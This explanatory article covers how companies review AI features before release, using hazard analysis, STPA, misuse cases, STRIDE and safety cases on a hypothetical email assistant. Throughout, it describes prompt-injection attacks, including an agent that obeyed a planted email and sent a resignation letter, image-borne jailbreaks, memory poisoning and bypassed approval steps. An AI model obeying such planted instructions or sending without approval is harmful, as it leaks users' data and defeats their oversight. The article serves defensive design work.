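# How companies review the safety of AI features before release

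## What a safety review of an AI feature has to decide

An AI feature is a function in a product that runs on one or more AI models, together with the interface, permissions, tools and filters around those models. Examples include a button that drafts email replies, an image editor that takes typed instructions, and a chat window for health questions. In a safety review, a company works out how a feature could hurt people, sets rules and tests for it, and decides whether to release it. Aviation and nuclear power have had formal safety reviews since long before AI, and such reviews are now routine at large software companies. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI features and products between July 2025 and June 2026.

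Reviews vary a great deal in depth and vocabulary, but a review that is going to end in a decision has to settle four questions:

1. Which harms and misuse scenarios matter?
2. What may the feature do, and what must it never do?
3. Which measurements, at which values, count as success?
4. Who may approve the release, and who may stop it?

Reviewers have to decide which harms they are worried about before they can sensibly define what counts as a failure, and a test score means little until they have written that definition down.

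### Why testing the model is not enough

Companies that train large models test them before release, for example by asking a model for help with a cyberattack and counting how often it refuses. A product team that builds on a tested model could reasonably ask what is left to check.

A model that drafts email can write something rude, false or fraudulent, but a person reads the draft and decides whether to send it. If the same model is given access to the inbox and a tool that sends mail, a mistake can reach a stranger before anyone has read it. The inbox is also full of text from people other than the user, some of whom may be hostile.

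OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a prompt injection attack from the company's own testing. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page, to redirect what the system does. Atlas is a web browser with an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks over several steps, here by clicking and typing for the user. OpenAI had trained a program to attack this agent, and the program planted an email in the user's inbox with an instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for a draft out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed the instruction, and sent the resignation letter instead. A feature that could only write drafts would have left the letter unsent.

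Sending is just one permission. Memory brings its own trouble: an agent that reads personal data becomes riskier if it can also store that data from one session to the next, as IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, points out. The audience matters as well. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, give the example of one language model in two jobs, helping with creative writing and summarising patient records. The second job can plainly do more damage. (Red teaming is testing in which people or programs act as adversaries to find failures. Bullwinkel and colleagues do it at Microsoft.)

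A model that does well in tests with one kind of input can fail with another. The same Microsoft team tested a model that accepts both text and images. It usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the testers put the malicious instructions in an image. The team also found problems unrelated to AI. One video-processing product had a flaw that no test of the model would have revealed: it used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common piece of video software, that could have let an attacker reach internal systems with a specially made video file.

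*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that a model's output changes with how people access it and whether it can search, and recommends testing the interface users will get as well as the API. According to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), most safety evaluations still send a model isolated prompts without its product context, which is one reason their scores often fail to predict what happens in deployment.

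Model tests can still help a product team decide what to test in the feature. Bullwinkel and colleagues note, for example, that a small model that cannot read instructions in an obscure encoding does not need a test for attacks in that encoding. The team would do better to use that time to test the inbox.

### Which harms matter

The first decision is based on misuse scenarios, which specify who could use the feature to cause harm, by what general route, to whom and how badly. "Scammers might abuse the assistant" is too vague to test, but an engineer can test whether the assistant forwards a user's tax documents to a stranger who sends an email with hidden instructions. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the damage and working backwards to the routes that could cause it, because teams that start from clever attacks tend to find problems with little real-world relevance.

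Besides being deliberately misused, a feature can fail by accident or do harm in ordinary use while working as its makers intended.

In deliberate misuse, a person means to do harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper about much larger dangers, defines misuse as a user instructing the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. That definition is slightly too narrow for a product review, because an attacker may not need to open the product at all. In the resignation case, the user was the victim.

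In an accidental failure, the feature gets something wrong without anyone intending harm. For example, an agent books a medical appointment for the wrong date, and the patient's health may suffer. Shah and colleagues distinguish mistakes, where the system does not know that its output will cause harm, from misalignment, where it knowingly acts against the developer's intent. For the product team, both are accidental failures because no person intended the result, but the remedies differ. Shah and colleagues expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to reduce mistakes drastically. For misalignment, they borrow from computer security and treat the system as an untrusted insider.

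Harm from ordinary use is the hardest to see. The user has no bad intent and the feature works as its designers wanted, but someone still ends up worse off. Microsoft names emotional dependency and misplaced trust as risks of conversational AI. A person can become dependent on a chat companion without any single reply breaking a rule, so a test that grades replies one at a time could miss the problem. The usual categories for AI risk have no obvious place for this kind of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as the legal blog Inside Privacy summarises it, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with systemic risks meaning harms to society at large.

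In practice, the kinds of harm overlap. Microsoft's health team worried about a user who asks about calf pain and does not mention a recent long-haul flight. The answer might be factually correct and still unsafe for that person. Whether the team calls this a failure or ordinary use hardly matters, as long as someone considers the case. Separating the kinds of harm is still useful, because a team that thinks only about attackers will test only for attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues complain that most AI safety research has this narrow focus, even though harmful content is probably worse when it reaches a user who never asked for it.

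Reviewers rank harms by severity and likelihood because the list soon grows too long to treat every item alike. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened, and likelihood is how probable it is over a stated period or number of uses. IMDA treats risk as a function of the two and lists factors that raise each. Severity is higher when an action is hard to undo, such as sending an email to an outsider, than when it is easy to undo, such as scheduling a meeting. Likelihood rises with the agent's freedom to choose its own steps and with its exposure to untrusted text. An email agent that reads incoming mail and sends replies unprompted therefore rates high on both.

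### What the feature may and must not do

The second decision is how to turn the worrying scenarios into behaviour limits, which are written rules about what a feature may, must or must not do. For the email feature, the rules might be that it may draft a message to anyone, but must not send a message outside the company until the user has approved that message, and must not follow instructions in incoming mail.

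A programmer can enforce the approval rule in ordinary code, by blocking the sending tool until the user clicks to approve, but the rule about incoming mail depends on the model telling the user's instructions apart from everyone else's, which language models do unreliably. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model which receives untrusted input can produce any output. IMDA therefore prefers limits in the system to limits in the prompt, such as removing an agent's access to a tool instead of telling it not to use the tool.

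Approval steps are the common compromise. OpenAI often designs its agents to ask before they send an email or complete a purchase. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, needs the user's explicit approval for every action that sends or modifies content, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. Reviewers have to decide, preferably before release, whether an instruction like "deal with my inbox" gives permission to send. Approval also becomes less effective when people are asked for it repeatedly. IMDA warns of alert fatigue, and suggests that when people almost never reject an agent's proposals, they may have stopped reading them.

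Dayos, a business automation company whose case IMDA describes, ranked potential harms to set limits on its agent for internal IT requests. Before release, it scored every type of request on how severe an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a human could realistically check each step. The agent now handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. It does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes.

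### What counts as success

A safety metric estimates how often or how badly a feature causes or permits harm. The simplest is the violation rate, the share of tested inputs on which the feature breaks one of its limits. An assistant that refuses everything has a violation rate of zero, so a team also needs to measure over-refusal, the blocking of requests that the limits allow.

The numbers come from different kinds of test. An offline evaluation runs the feature on a fixed set of inputs, with no live users. It is repeatable, so it suits comparisons between versions, but it can only measure harms that the inputs already cover. Red teaming takes more human effort and can find harms that nobody had listed. An A/B test gives randomly chosen users different versions of the live product and compares the results. It can reveal things no laboratory test would, such as whether a warning changes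 what people do, but it is a poor first test for severe harms because it exposes real people to any faults in the version they receive.

A single run of a test proves little, since a model may answer the same request differently each time. When Bullwinkel and colleagues checked an image generator for gender bias, they sent each prompt 50 times. Detecting rare failures takes far more runs. If a feature passes 1,000 independent trials without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. At a million uses a day, that would mean up to about 3,000 violations daily. Whether this is tolerable depends on how severe each violation is, since 3,000 leaked documents would do far more harm than 3,000 clumsy sentences.

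The threshold depends on how much residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards are in place) the company will accept, so statistics alone cannot set it. Safeguards also have drawbacks. When Microsoft made a child-safety filter on an image generator more sensitive, it accepted that the filter would block some harmless pictures. That trade-off seems right for a harm that serious, but it would be unreasonable for a risk of ugly typography. Companies have no common scale for these decisions. Even for the most powerful models, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the consistent use of risk acceptance criteria across developers as an unsolved problem.

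### Who may approve or stop the release

A release gate is a condition that a feature must meet before it reaches more users. For example, a company could require that no more than one in 1,000 emails containing injected instructions causes the assistant to send anything. This requirement is a gate only if a named person can hold the release when the rate is higher.

The most demanding basis for a release decision is a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Few companies appear to write a full one for a single feature. The paper covers developers of frontier models but not firms that build products on those models, and it calls the method "early-stage" for AI. Most feature reviews do include some parts of a safety case, such as test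 evidence and a description of the intended use.

Evidence about a product does not determine who has the authority to act on that evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which examines a safety case for a model, points out that product evaluation gives no assurance that an organisation will resist economic incentives to weaken its controls. IMDA suggests that senior leaders set the permitted uses, product teams handle requirements and testing, and security teams attack the result. That is sensible, but it leaves open what happens if the security team objects a week before launch, which a review ought to settle in writing.

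Besides approving or rejecting a feature, the approver can also choose a staged release, in which the feature goes to successively larger groups, with a decision at each step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists release to limited groups as a way to reduce risk. Copilot Cowork, for instance, went to an early-access programme in March 2026 and became generally available in June. A small first group limits how many people an unexpected problem can hurt, but it may be too small to reveal a rare problem.

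### Which decisions can come before the code

A team can do much of a review without any software. The team needs only a one-page description of the email feature to know that the feature will read text written by strangers and send messages that nobody can unsend.

| Decision | Before any code exists | With a working system |
|---|---|---|
| Harms and misuse scenarios | Who uses the feature, what it can reach, how severe each harm would be | How likely each harm is; failures nobody predicted |
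| Behaviour limits | Prohibitions, permissions, approval steps | Whether the limits hold, and whether testers can apply them to real outputs |
| Metrics and thresholds | What to measure and the worst acceptable result | The actual results, including over-refusal |
| Approval | Who signs, who can stop, what evidence they need | The decision itself, at each stage of release |

Reviewers can usually judge in advance how severe a harm would be, but they usually can't tell how likely it is. It is better to set thresholds before seeing the test results, because a team that already knows its violation rate is 2% will be tempted to conclude that 2% is fine. Permissions are easiest to change at the planning stage, before other parts of the product depend on them.

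Some questions cannot be answered even when the product is finished. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that agents' behaviour in operation is hard to predict from tests before deployment alone. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also warns that results for one version of a model do not carry over to the next unless the company controls which version is running. A team whose supplier updates the model behind the email feature may therefore have to run its tests again, even if the team has not changed any code.

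## Methods for finding hazards and misuse in a design

A team that has only a design document can't test anything yet, but it can search the document for possible problems. Engineers call a systematic search a hazard analysis. An informal discussion will find some of the same problems, but a systematic method also requires the team to examine the dull parts of the design and produces a record that others can check.

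The methods that matter most here are FMEA, HAZOP, STPA, misuse cases and STRIDE. All of them are older than today's language models, and their inventors were concerned with different problems, from broken machine parts to computer crime. The differences are easiest to see on a single product, such as a hypothetical email assistant. It has a language model, tools that search the user's inbox, contacts and files, a tool that sends messages, and a screen where the user types instructions. In this first design, when a user types "answer Anna about the contract", the assistant finds the conversation, writes a reply, attaches the contract and sends it without anyone's approval.

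### When a part fails or strays

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) dates back to a 1949 US military procedure. It starts with a list of the parts of a machine or the steps of a process and produces a ranked table of possible failures. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, a paper about health care, lists the usual steps: choose a high-risk process, assemble people from several disciplines, draw a flowchart, write down how each step could fail, with causes and effects, and score each failure.

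FMEA is good at finding ordinary bugs. For the email assistant, the table might begin with the contact search, which could return the wrong Anna, so the assistant must show the full address next to every name. The sending tool could lose its connection, try again and deliver the same message twice, so each message needs an identifier that lets the mail server discard a duplicate.

The scores decide which failures the team tackles first. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, describes the procedure. The team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection, where 10 means severe, very likely or impossible to detect. Then it multiplies:

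risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Suppose the assistant could attach a confidential medical file to a message to a stranger. The team rates this 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence because it should be rare, and 3 for detection because a filter catches most such files. The assistant could also sign off too casually in a formal letter, which the team rates 3 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 5 for detection. Multiplying the three ratings gives 60 in both cases, so a team working down the list would treat the leaked file and the casual sign-off as equally urgent.

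The ratings are ordinal, meaning they put things in order without measuring the distance between them. A 10 is worse than a 5 but not necessarily twice as bad, so another article in Quality Digest calls multiplying such numbers mathematically invalid. If the team had labelled its worst severity 100 instead of 10, the order of severities would be the same, but the leak would score 600. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* calls the method "seriously flawed" from a technical point of view. According to Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator*, the car industry's newer handbook stops multiplying the ratings and has teams look up all three together in a table, so that low ratings on the other two can't cancel out a high severity. A product team without such a table could sort by severity first.

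Better scoring doesn't help with accidents in which no part fails. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry with the engines off, every device worked correctly and disabled its car as the ferry moved. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

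The email assistant could do something similar. A colleague asks the user about a salary figure in a conversation that includes a mailing list. The model writes an accurate answer, the sending tool replies to everyone in the conversation as its designers intended, and the whole department reads the figure. Because the model and the tool both worked as intended, this hazard has no obvious row in a table of broken parts.

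The British chemical company ICI developed HAZOP (hazard and operability study) in the 1960s. It starts from deviations from intended behavior instead of failures. The team states what each part of a process should do, then applies a fixed list of guide words to that statement, such as *no*, *more*, *as well as*, *part of*, *reverse* and *other than*. The team records the resulting deviations in a table with their causes, consequences and remedies.

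For the statement "send the reply to Anna", the guide word *more* suggests that ten people get it. *As well as* suggests an extra attachment, which leads to a requirement that the assistant attach only files the user has named. With some imagination, *reverse* suggests that the assistant takes orders from Anna's email instead of answering it. The guide words are quick to use and good at breaking a group's habits, but they depend on the statement being right. If the statement is "reply to everyone in the conversation", a reply that leaks salaries to ten people isn't a deviation.

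### STPA and the command to send

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a matter of control. One part of a system gives commands, another carries them out, and information about the result comes back. Accidents happen when the commands are wrong for the situation, even if nothing has broken. The analysis can start from a rough sketch of who controls what.

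The first step is to name the losses that the people with a stake in the system would find unacceptable, and then the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. For the email assistant, three losses will do:

- L-1: private information reaches someone the user did not choose.
- L-2: somebody loses money to a deception.
- L-3: the user misses something that mattered.

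The first hazard, H-1, is that a message goes out that the user has not agreed to, which can lead to L-1 or L-2. The second, H-2, is that a message the user needs to send does not go out in time, which can lead to L-3. Leveson and Thomas want hazards to be things the designer can control. The engineers of a nuclear plant can't control the wind, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. Similarly, the email company can't control what a stranger does with a leaked file, but it can control whether the file gets out.

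In the second step, the team draws the lines of control. The user commands the assistant, and the assistant commands the mail service. Delivery reports and drafts should travel in the opposite direction. In the first design, the user never sees a draft, so they have authority over sending but lack the information to use it. Leveson and Thomas write that just drawing the diagram can make flaws "painfully obvious".

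The diagram also shows how prompt injection can turn incoming mail into a command to the assistant. The mail should serve only as information, because its sender has no authority over the assistant.

The third step is to work out when each command would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft's automatic brakes, which are essential during landing but dangerous during takeoff. They insist on writing down the context, since engineers would never include a command that was unsafe in every context. They distinguish four kinds of unsafe control action, which apply to "send" as follows.

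| Kind of unsafe action | When "send" is unsafe | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The command is missing | The user asks for a reply before a deadline, and the assistant leaves it in the drafts folder (H-2) | The assistant must send an approved message promptly or warn the user that it has not |
| The command occurs | The assistant sends a message whose text, recipients or attachments the user has not seen (H-1) | The sending tool must stay locked until the user approves that exact message |
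| The timing or order is wrong | Anna withdraws her offer while the user's acceptance waits in a queue, and the assistant then sends the acceptance (H-1) | Just before sending, ordinary code must check for new messages in the conversation and return the draft to the user if it finds any |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The user lets the assistant answer routine mail during a holiday, and it carries on after the user is back (H-1) | Every standing permission must have an end date |

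The last kind applies only to commands that have a duration. Sending a single message has no duration, so the example in that row is a standing permission.

Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds "provably complete". That is true of the kinds, but the team still has to think of the contexts, such as the holiday, because the method doesn't supply them.

In the fourth step, the team looks for causes. The assistant might send an unseen message because the approval code has a bug, or because the code treats approval of a first draft as covering a revised one. The assistant might also have a false picture of the situation, which Leveson and Thomas call a flawed process model. For example, a stranger could claim in an email that the user has already agreed, and the model could accept the claim. To cover security, the analyst also considers how an adversary could inject, fake, alter or block the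 information that each decision relies on. This adds another requirement for the email assistant: ordinary code must record the user's click, and no text that the model reads may count as approval.

STPA is a worst-case method, so an analyst may not exclude an unsafe action just because it is unlikely or a safeguard would catch it. This suits a team at the planning stage, when it has no likelihood estimates.

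Researchers have begun to apply STPA to agents. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using STPA to find hazards, then turning the resulting requirements into rules about where data may flow and in what order an agent may use its tools. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a calendar agent for which concerns about privacy and timely communication lead to two such requirements: withhold unrelated private information, and notify attendees after an event changes. For the email assistant, a rule might be that nothing from the medical folder may enter a message to an outside address. A program can enforce that rule without interpreting the message, provided it can track where the text came from. Doshi and colleagues hope that such rules will also reduce how often an agent has to ask the user for confirmation.

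The main objection to STPA is how much work it takes. Leveson and Thomas report that, in many comparisons, STPA found everything the older methods found and more, with much less time and money. Both advocate the method, so independent experiments would be better evidence. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes STPA as labour-intensive and says its use is limited by its cost rather than its value. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, reports that a more formal version of the fourth step often catches previously unknown flaws, but has more steps and takes longer to teach.

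Having a language model draft the analysis can save labour. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* presents a tool that does this and applies STPA to the tool itself, because an analysis tool that misses hazards is itself hazardous. A small team could also reduce the work by analysing only the commands that are hard to undo, which for the email assistant are "send" and perhaps "delete".

### Misuse cases

STPA analysts consider attackers late in the process, as one cause among many, while analysts using misuse cases consider them near the start. Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl first proposed misuse cases in 2000, and other researchers had extended and tested the technique by the time of their review, *Misuse Cases for Identifying System Dependability Threats* (2008).

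Software designers often describe a product through use cases, which are short accounts of someone getting something done with it. In *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, Sindre and Opdahl define a misuse case as the inverse, a completed sequence of actions that ends in loss for the organisation or someone else with a stake in the system. In their worked example, a crook obtains an operator's password at an online shop.

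The team writes the ordinary use cases first because, as Sindre and Opdahl put it, "If there is nothing to use, there is nothing to misuse". It then adds the likely misusers and looks for the ordinary functions that each misuse depends on. Sindre and Opdahl provide a long template for the details. Here is a shortened version for two people who might abuse the email assistant.

| | A user who runs scams | An outsider who plants instructions |
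|---|---|---|
| Misuser | An account holder with ordinary skills who wants money | A stranger who knows the user's address and has no access to the account |
| Functions used | Drafting and sending | Reading mail, searching files and sending |
| Path | The user has the assistant write to many strangers in the name of a trusted firm and handle their replies | The stranger sends a message with hidden instructions. The user later asks for something unrelated, and the assistant follows the instructions and sends out a private file |
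| Assumption | The assistant will write to any number of strangers | The assistant obeys text in incoming mail and can send without the user |
| Worst outcome | Many people lose their savings | The stranger has the file and the user never finds out |
| What must not happen | The assistant helps to deceive people for money | Someone other than the user causes a message to leave the account |
| Design requirements | Cap messages to new recipients, refuse to impersonate firms, let staff suspend accounts quickly | Lock the sending tool until the user approves, and give the model no way to open the lock |

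Requiring the user's approval before sending is a good defence against an outsider who plants hidden instructions, but it does not stop a scammer who is the user and will approve every message. A team that had thought only about hidden instructions could easily have decided that this approval step provided enough human oversight and missed the scammer.

Sindre and Opdahl would object to the last row of the table at an early stage, because they warn against choosing defences too soon. They treat what must not happen as a requirement and how to prevent it as a matter of design. The assumptions are often a better place to look, because a misuse fails if its assumption stops being true. For example, if the assistant can only save drafts, the outsider's plan fails even without sophisticated filtering.

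This kind of analysis also shows the full cost of a function. Sindre and Opdahl imagine a useful but nonessential function that is cheap to build but allows a dangerous misuse that is expensive to prevent. The cost of the function then includes the cost of the protection, and the team may be wise to drop the function. Answering mail unsupervised during a holiday might well be such a function. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* similarly advises teams to rethink a feature if they can't defend it without unacceptable harm to someone.

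Misuse cases give the team stories that non-specialists can read and argue with, but somebody has to think of each story. They also tend to overlook people who mean no harm. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) has a simple exercise that helps with the second problem. The team lists every use it can imagine, "no matter how outlandish", and sorts the list into intended uses, misuses and unsupported uses. Unsupported uses are foreseeable, but nobody designed or tested the system for them. In the guide's example, a hospital allocates beds using predictions of how long patients will stay, and an insurer, without hacking anything, uses the same predictions to refuse claims. For the email assistant, an unsupported use might be a landlord relying on it to serve eviction notices.

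### STRIDE

Security engineers more often use a checklist called STRIDE. It is a method of threat modelling, the structured search for ways a system could be harmed, traditionally by attackers. Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), an article from a security firm, traces STRIDE to Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, who developed it at Microsoft in the 1990s. The analyst starts with a diagram of the system's parts, the data that flows between them and the trust boundaries, where data crosses from a less trusted area into a more trusted one. The analyst then goes through the diagram using six categories of threat, whose initials form the name STRIDE, and lists the threats to each part.

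- **Spoofing** is pretending to be someone else. A stranger poses as the user's accountant, so the assistant must show whether the mail service could verify the sender.
- **Tampering** is changing data without permission. Someone alters an address in the contact list, so the assistant must flag a changed address before using it.
- **Repudiation** is denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise. The user says "I never approved that", so the company needs a log of approvals that nobody can edit.
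- **Information disclosure** covers the leaked medical file, and leads to the rule about the medical folder.
- **Denial of service** is making a system unusable. A flood of junk mail uses up the assistant's daily allowance, so the team must limit how much work any one sender can cause.
- **Elevation of privilege** is gaining powers one should not have. A stranger's email gets the assistant to send something, which leads back to the lock on the sending tool.

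The list took little effort, and the entries on repudiation and denial of service are new. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework MAESTRO* describes STRIDE as a good starting point for AI agents because it is easy to apply and finds the common weaknesses.

The scammer is harder to place in STRIDE's categories, because the scammer has a valid account and attacks people outside the system. STRIDE also helps little with honest mistakes. It works best when each part of the diagram has one role, but Bishop Fox points out that agents act as users, services and data pipelines at once, and recommends treating them as potential insider threats. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) adds that STRIDE misses attacks that build up over several steps. In the resignation case from OpenAI's testing, the inbox stored a message, the model read it and the sending tool sent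 a letter. An analyst who inspected each part separately could have passed all three.

### What is different about AI

An AI feature accepts almost any input, so a team cannot list what goes in and what should come out, as it can for a brake or a payment form. The email assistant has to deal with anything that anyone might write, in any language, so a list of the ways the model could fail would never be complete. It is more practical to analyse what the assistant can do than what people might write to it, because a malicious email can be phrased in endless ways but the assistant has only one tool for sending email.

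Because outputs vary between runs, Microsoft advises teams to consider the range of possible behaviour, including rare and severe outcomes, and to limit the damage a failure can do instead of trying to enforce perfect behaviour.

Another difficulty is that adversaries, unlike physical hazards such as corrosion, adapt to defences. A scammer who hits a limit on messages, for example, will open a second account. Sindre and Opdahl suggest repeating the analysis once the team has chosen its defences, because attackers will look for other openings. This was already good advice for online shops, and it matters more for AI features, which anyone who can write an email can try to attack.

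The hardest problem is estimating how often each part will fail. Many older methods require this estimate, which makes sense for parts that wear out at a steady rate. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people don't fail in that way, so the probabilities have no sound basis. Hardware can also fail more often than expected. They cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

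Microsoft concludes that teams should stop multiplying impact by likelihood to set priorities, because even a very rare event happens daily in a product with billions of interactions a day. It recommends ranking problems by impact and using likelihood to choose the response. Staff can handle rare, severe cases by hand, while frequent ones need automatic controls. This avoids giving a rare, severe problem the same priority as a frequent, minor one. However, almost any feature that can send mail could conceivably cause a catastrophe, so teams have to insist on a believable route to the harm, or everything will end up at the top of the list.

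*STRIDE-AI* (2026) describes an analysis of an assistant that reads incoming email. The analysts identified hidden instructions as a likely threat, and tests confirmed that the model obeyed them. They scored the risk at 20 (4 for likelihood × 5 for impact), which they rated critical. They then cleaned the incoming text and marked it as separate from the system's own instructions. After another round of tests, the score fell to 10 (2 × 5), or medium, though the paper notes that no current defence removes the risk entirely. Only the likelihood score improved, and the evidence for that came from attacking the assistant rather than from the diagram.

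### Microsoft's categories for agents

Microsoft invented STRIDE, so its additions are a fair guide to what the older categories lack. In a 2026 article on its security practices, Microsoft says that traditional threat models don't account for prompt injection or malicious interactions between tools, and that AI removes the separate trust zones that its older process relied on.

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team published a list of the ways agents fail. *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) explains that the list separates security failures, such as a loss of confidentiality, from safety failures, such as giving some users worse service than others. The list also separates failures unique to agents from older ones, such as bias, that become more serious in agents. It differs from STRIDE mainly by including safety failures, which don't need an attacker.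 In the worked example in Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, an attacker plants false information in an email assistant's memory and later uses it to extract data.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven categories after a year of testing real agents. The right-hand column gives a rough comparison with STRIDE.

| New category | What it could mean for an email assistant | Nearest in STRIDE |
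|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | The plain-language description of an outside add-on contains instructions that change the assistant's behaviour | Tampering |
| Goal hijacking | Planted text looks like part of the user's task and quietly replaces its aim | None close |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised calendar agent claims permissions it does not have, and the assistant believes it | Spoofing, elevation of privilege |
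| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | An image looks harmless to people but carries instructions for an assistant that works by looking at the screen | None close |
| Session context contamination | Something the assistant reads early on biases everything it does later in the session | None close |
| Abuse of plugins and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools | A malicious add-on overrides a trusted one | Tampering, elevation of privilege |
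| Capability or architecture disclosure | The assistant reveals which actions trigger a request for approval | Information disclosure |

Four of these are familiar threats delivered in a new way, usually through ordinary language instead of code. The other three have no close counterpart among familiar threats because they can occur without any single part breaking a rule. In session context contamination, for example, each step can look normal.

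For each category, Microsoft wants the team to ask whether the failure can happen in its system, under what conditions, and whether some control would detect or prevent it. Microsoft calls the list "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". Its own development rules also include threat modelling for agents, with a focus on tool misuse, permission escalation, poisoned memory and interference between agents. Microsoft says more than 3,000 engineers have attended workshops on it.

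The update reports that bypassing human approval was the failure Microsoft's testers exploited most consistently. Sometimes people had grown tired of requests, and sometimes a series of steps that each looked harmless added up to something that a person should have reviewed. The lock on the sending tool therefore needs to be specified in more detail. Ordinary code, not the model's judgement, must trigger the approval request every time, and the request must be built from the actual command, with its real recipients and attachments, not from the agent's own description. Actions that are hard to undo should need stricter approval than the rest. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* lists added complexity, slower responses and the burden of human approval among the trade-offs of such measures.

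The seven additions also show the limits of forecasting. The 2025 list drew on Microsoft's own red teaming, advice from across the company and interviews with outside practitioners, so it was about as well informed as such a list could be. A year of testing confirmed some of its predictions, disproved others and turned up failures that nobody had anticipated. This was partly because the technology changed, as agents that operate a screen had only recently moved from research into products. A product team that brainstorms hazards for an afternoon will probably miss more.

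### Coverage and frequency

A finished analysis is good evidence of coverage. If the assistant can give five commands, the four kinds of unsafe action produce twenty questions, and a reviewer can check whether each has been answered. Reviewers can also trace the reasoning behind a safeguard. The sending tool is locked because the assistant might send a message the user has not seen (hazard H-1), which can lead to the loss of private information (L-1). If a product manager later proposes to skip approval for short replies, anyone can follow the chain and see which loss becomes possible again. Sindre and Opdahl similarly note that if someone publishes a recipe for an attack the team had considered unlikely, the team can look up the misuse case and find which defences to review again.

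The review covers only what the diagram shows. If the designers forgot that calendar invitations arrive in the inbox and that the assistant reads them, nobody will ask about invitations, however carefully they go through the categories. Microsoft warns teams to model the system as it operates, not the simplified version in the design documents, and to pay particular attention to how the software assembles the text that the model receives.

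Even a perfect diagram doesn't show how often a failure will happen. The same tables would describe both an assistant that obeys one planted instruction in fifty and one that obeys one in fifty thousand. The team needs tests to tell the two apart, and a threshold to decide whether either is good enough to release.

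## The safety case as an argument for release

Suppose the email team tests its assistant and finds that it obeys one planted instruction in fifty thousand, which is within the limit the team had set. Someone still has to explain why that result makes the assistant safe enough to release, because the testers' attacks may have been weaker than real ones and the tests may have missed some faults. In a safety case, the team answers these doubts in writing so that the person approving the release can check the reasoning as well as the test result.

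### How to build one

Buhl and colleagues list four components of a safety case: an objective that the system must meet, an argument that it does, evidence for the argument, and a scope, which is the setting where the argument holds. The objective has to concern an outcome. "We tested the assistant with the best available methods" doesn't qualify, because it describes what the team did and could be true of a dangerous assistant. Readers should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Typically the developer writes the case, an independent reviewer looks for flaws in it, and a board or regulator decides.

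Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, uses an insulin pump as an example. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". A design document defines the pump, a user's guide defines routine use, and official guidance defines "adequately safe", which here means that every risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Hawkins then divides the top claim into one sub-claim for each known hazard: blood sugar that drops too low, blood sugar that rises too high, and infection. The developers keep dividing these claims until a piece of evidence can directly support each one.

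A safety case for the email assistant could start with a single loss, private information reaching the wrong person.

| Part | First draft for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Fewer than one message in a million takes private information to someone the user did not choose |
| Setting | Office workers with company accounts, one sending tool, approval required for every message, a fixed version of the model |
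| Sub-claim 1 | No message leaves until the user approves it. Evidence: code review and tests of the sending tool |
| Sub-claim 2 | The approval screen shows the true recipients and attachments. Evidence: automatic comparison of screens with sent messages |
| Sub-claim 3 | Users notice mistakes before they approve. Evidence: a trial in which some drafts contain a deliberate error |
| Assumption | The assistant has no other way to get information out |

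The claim holds only in the stated setting, so the company needs a new argument if it later lets users switch approval off. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which classifies the elements of AI safety cases, separates constrained claims like this one from claims that assert safety outright.

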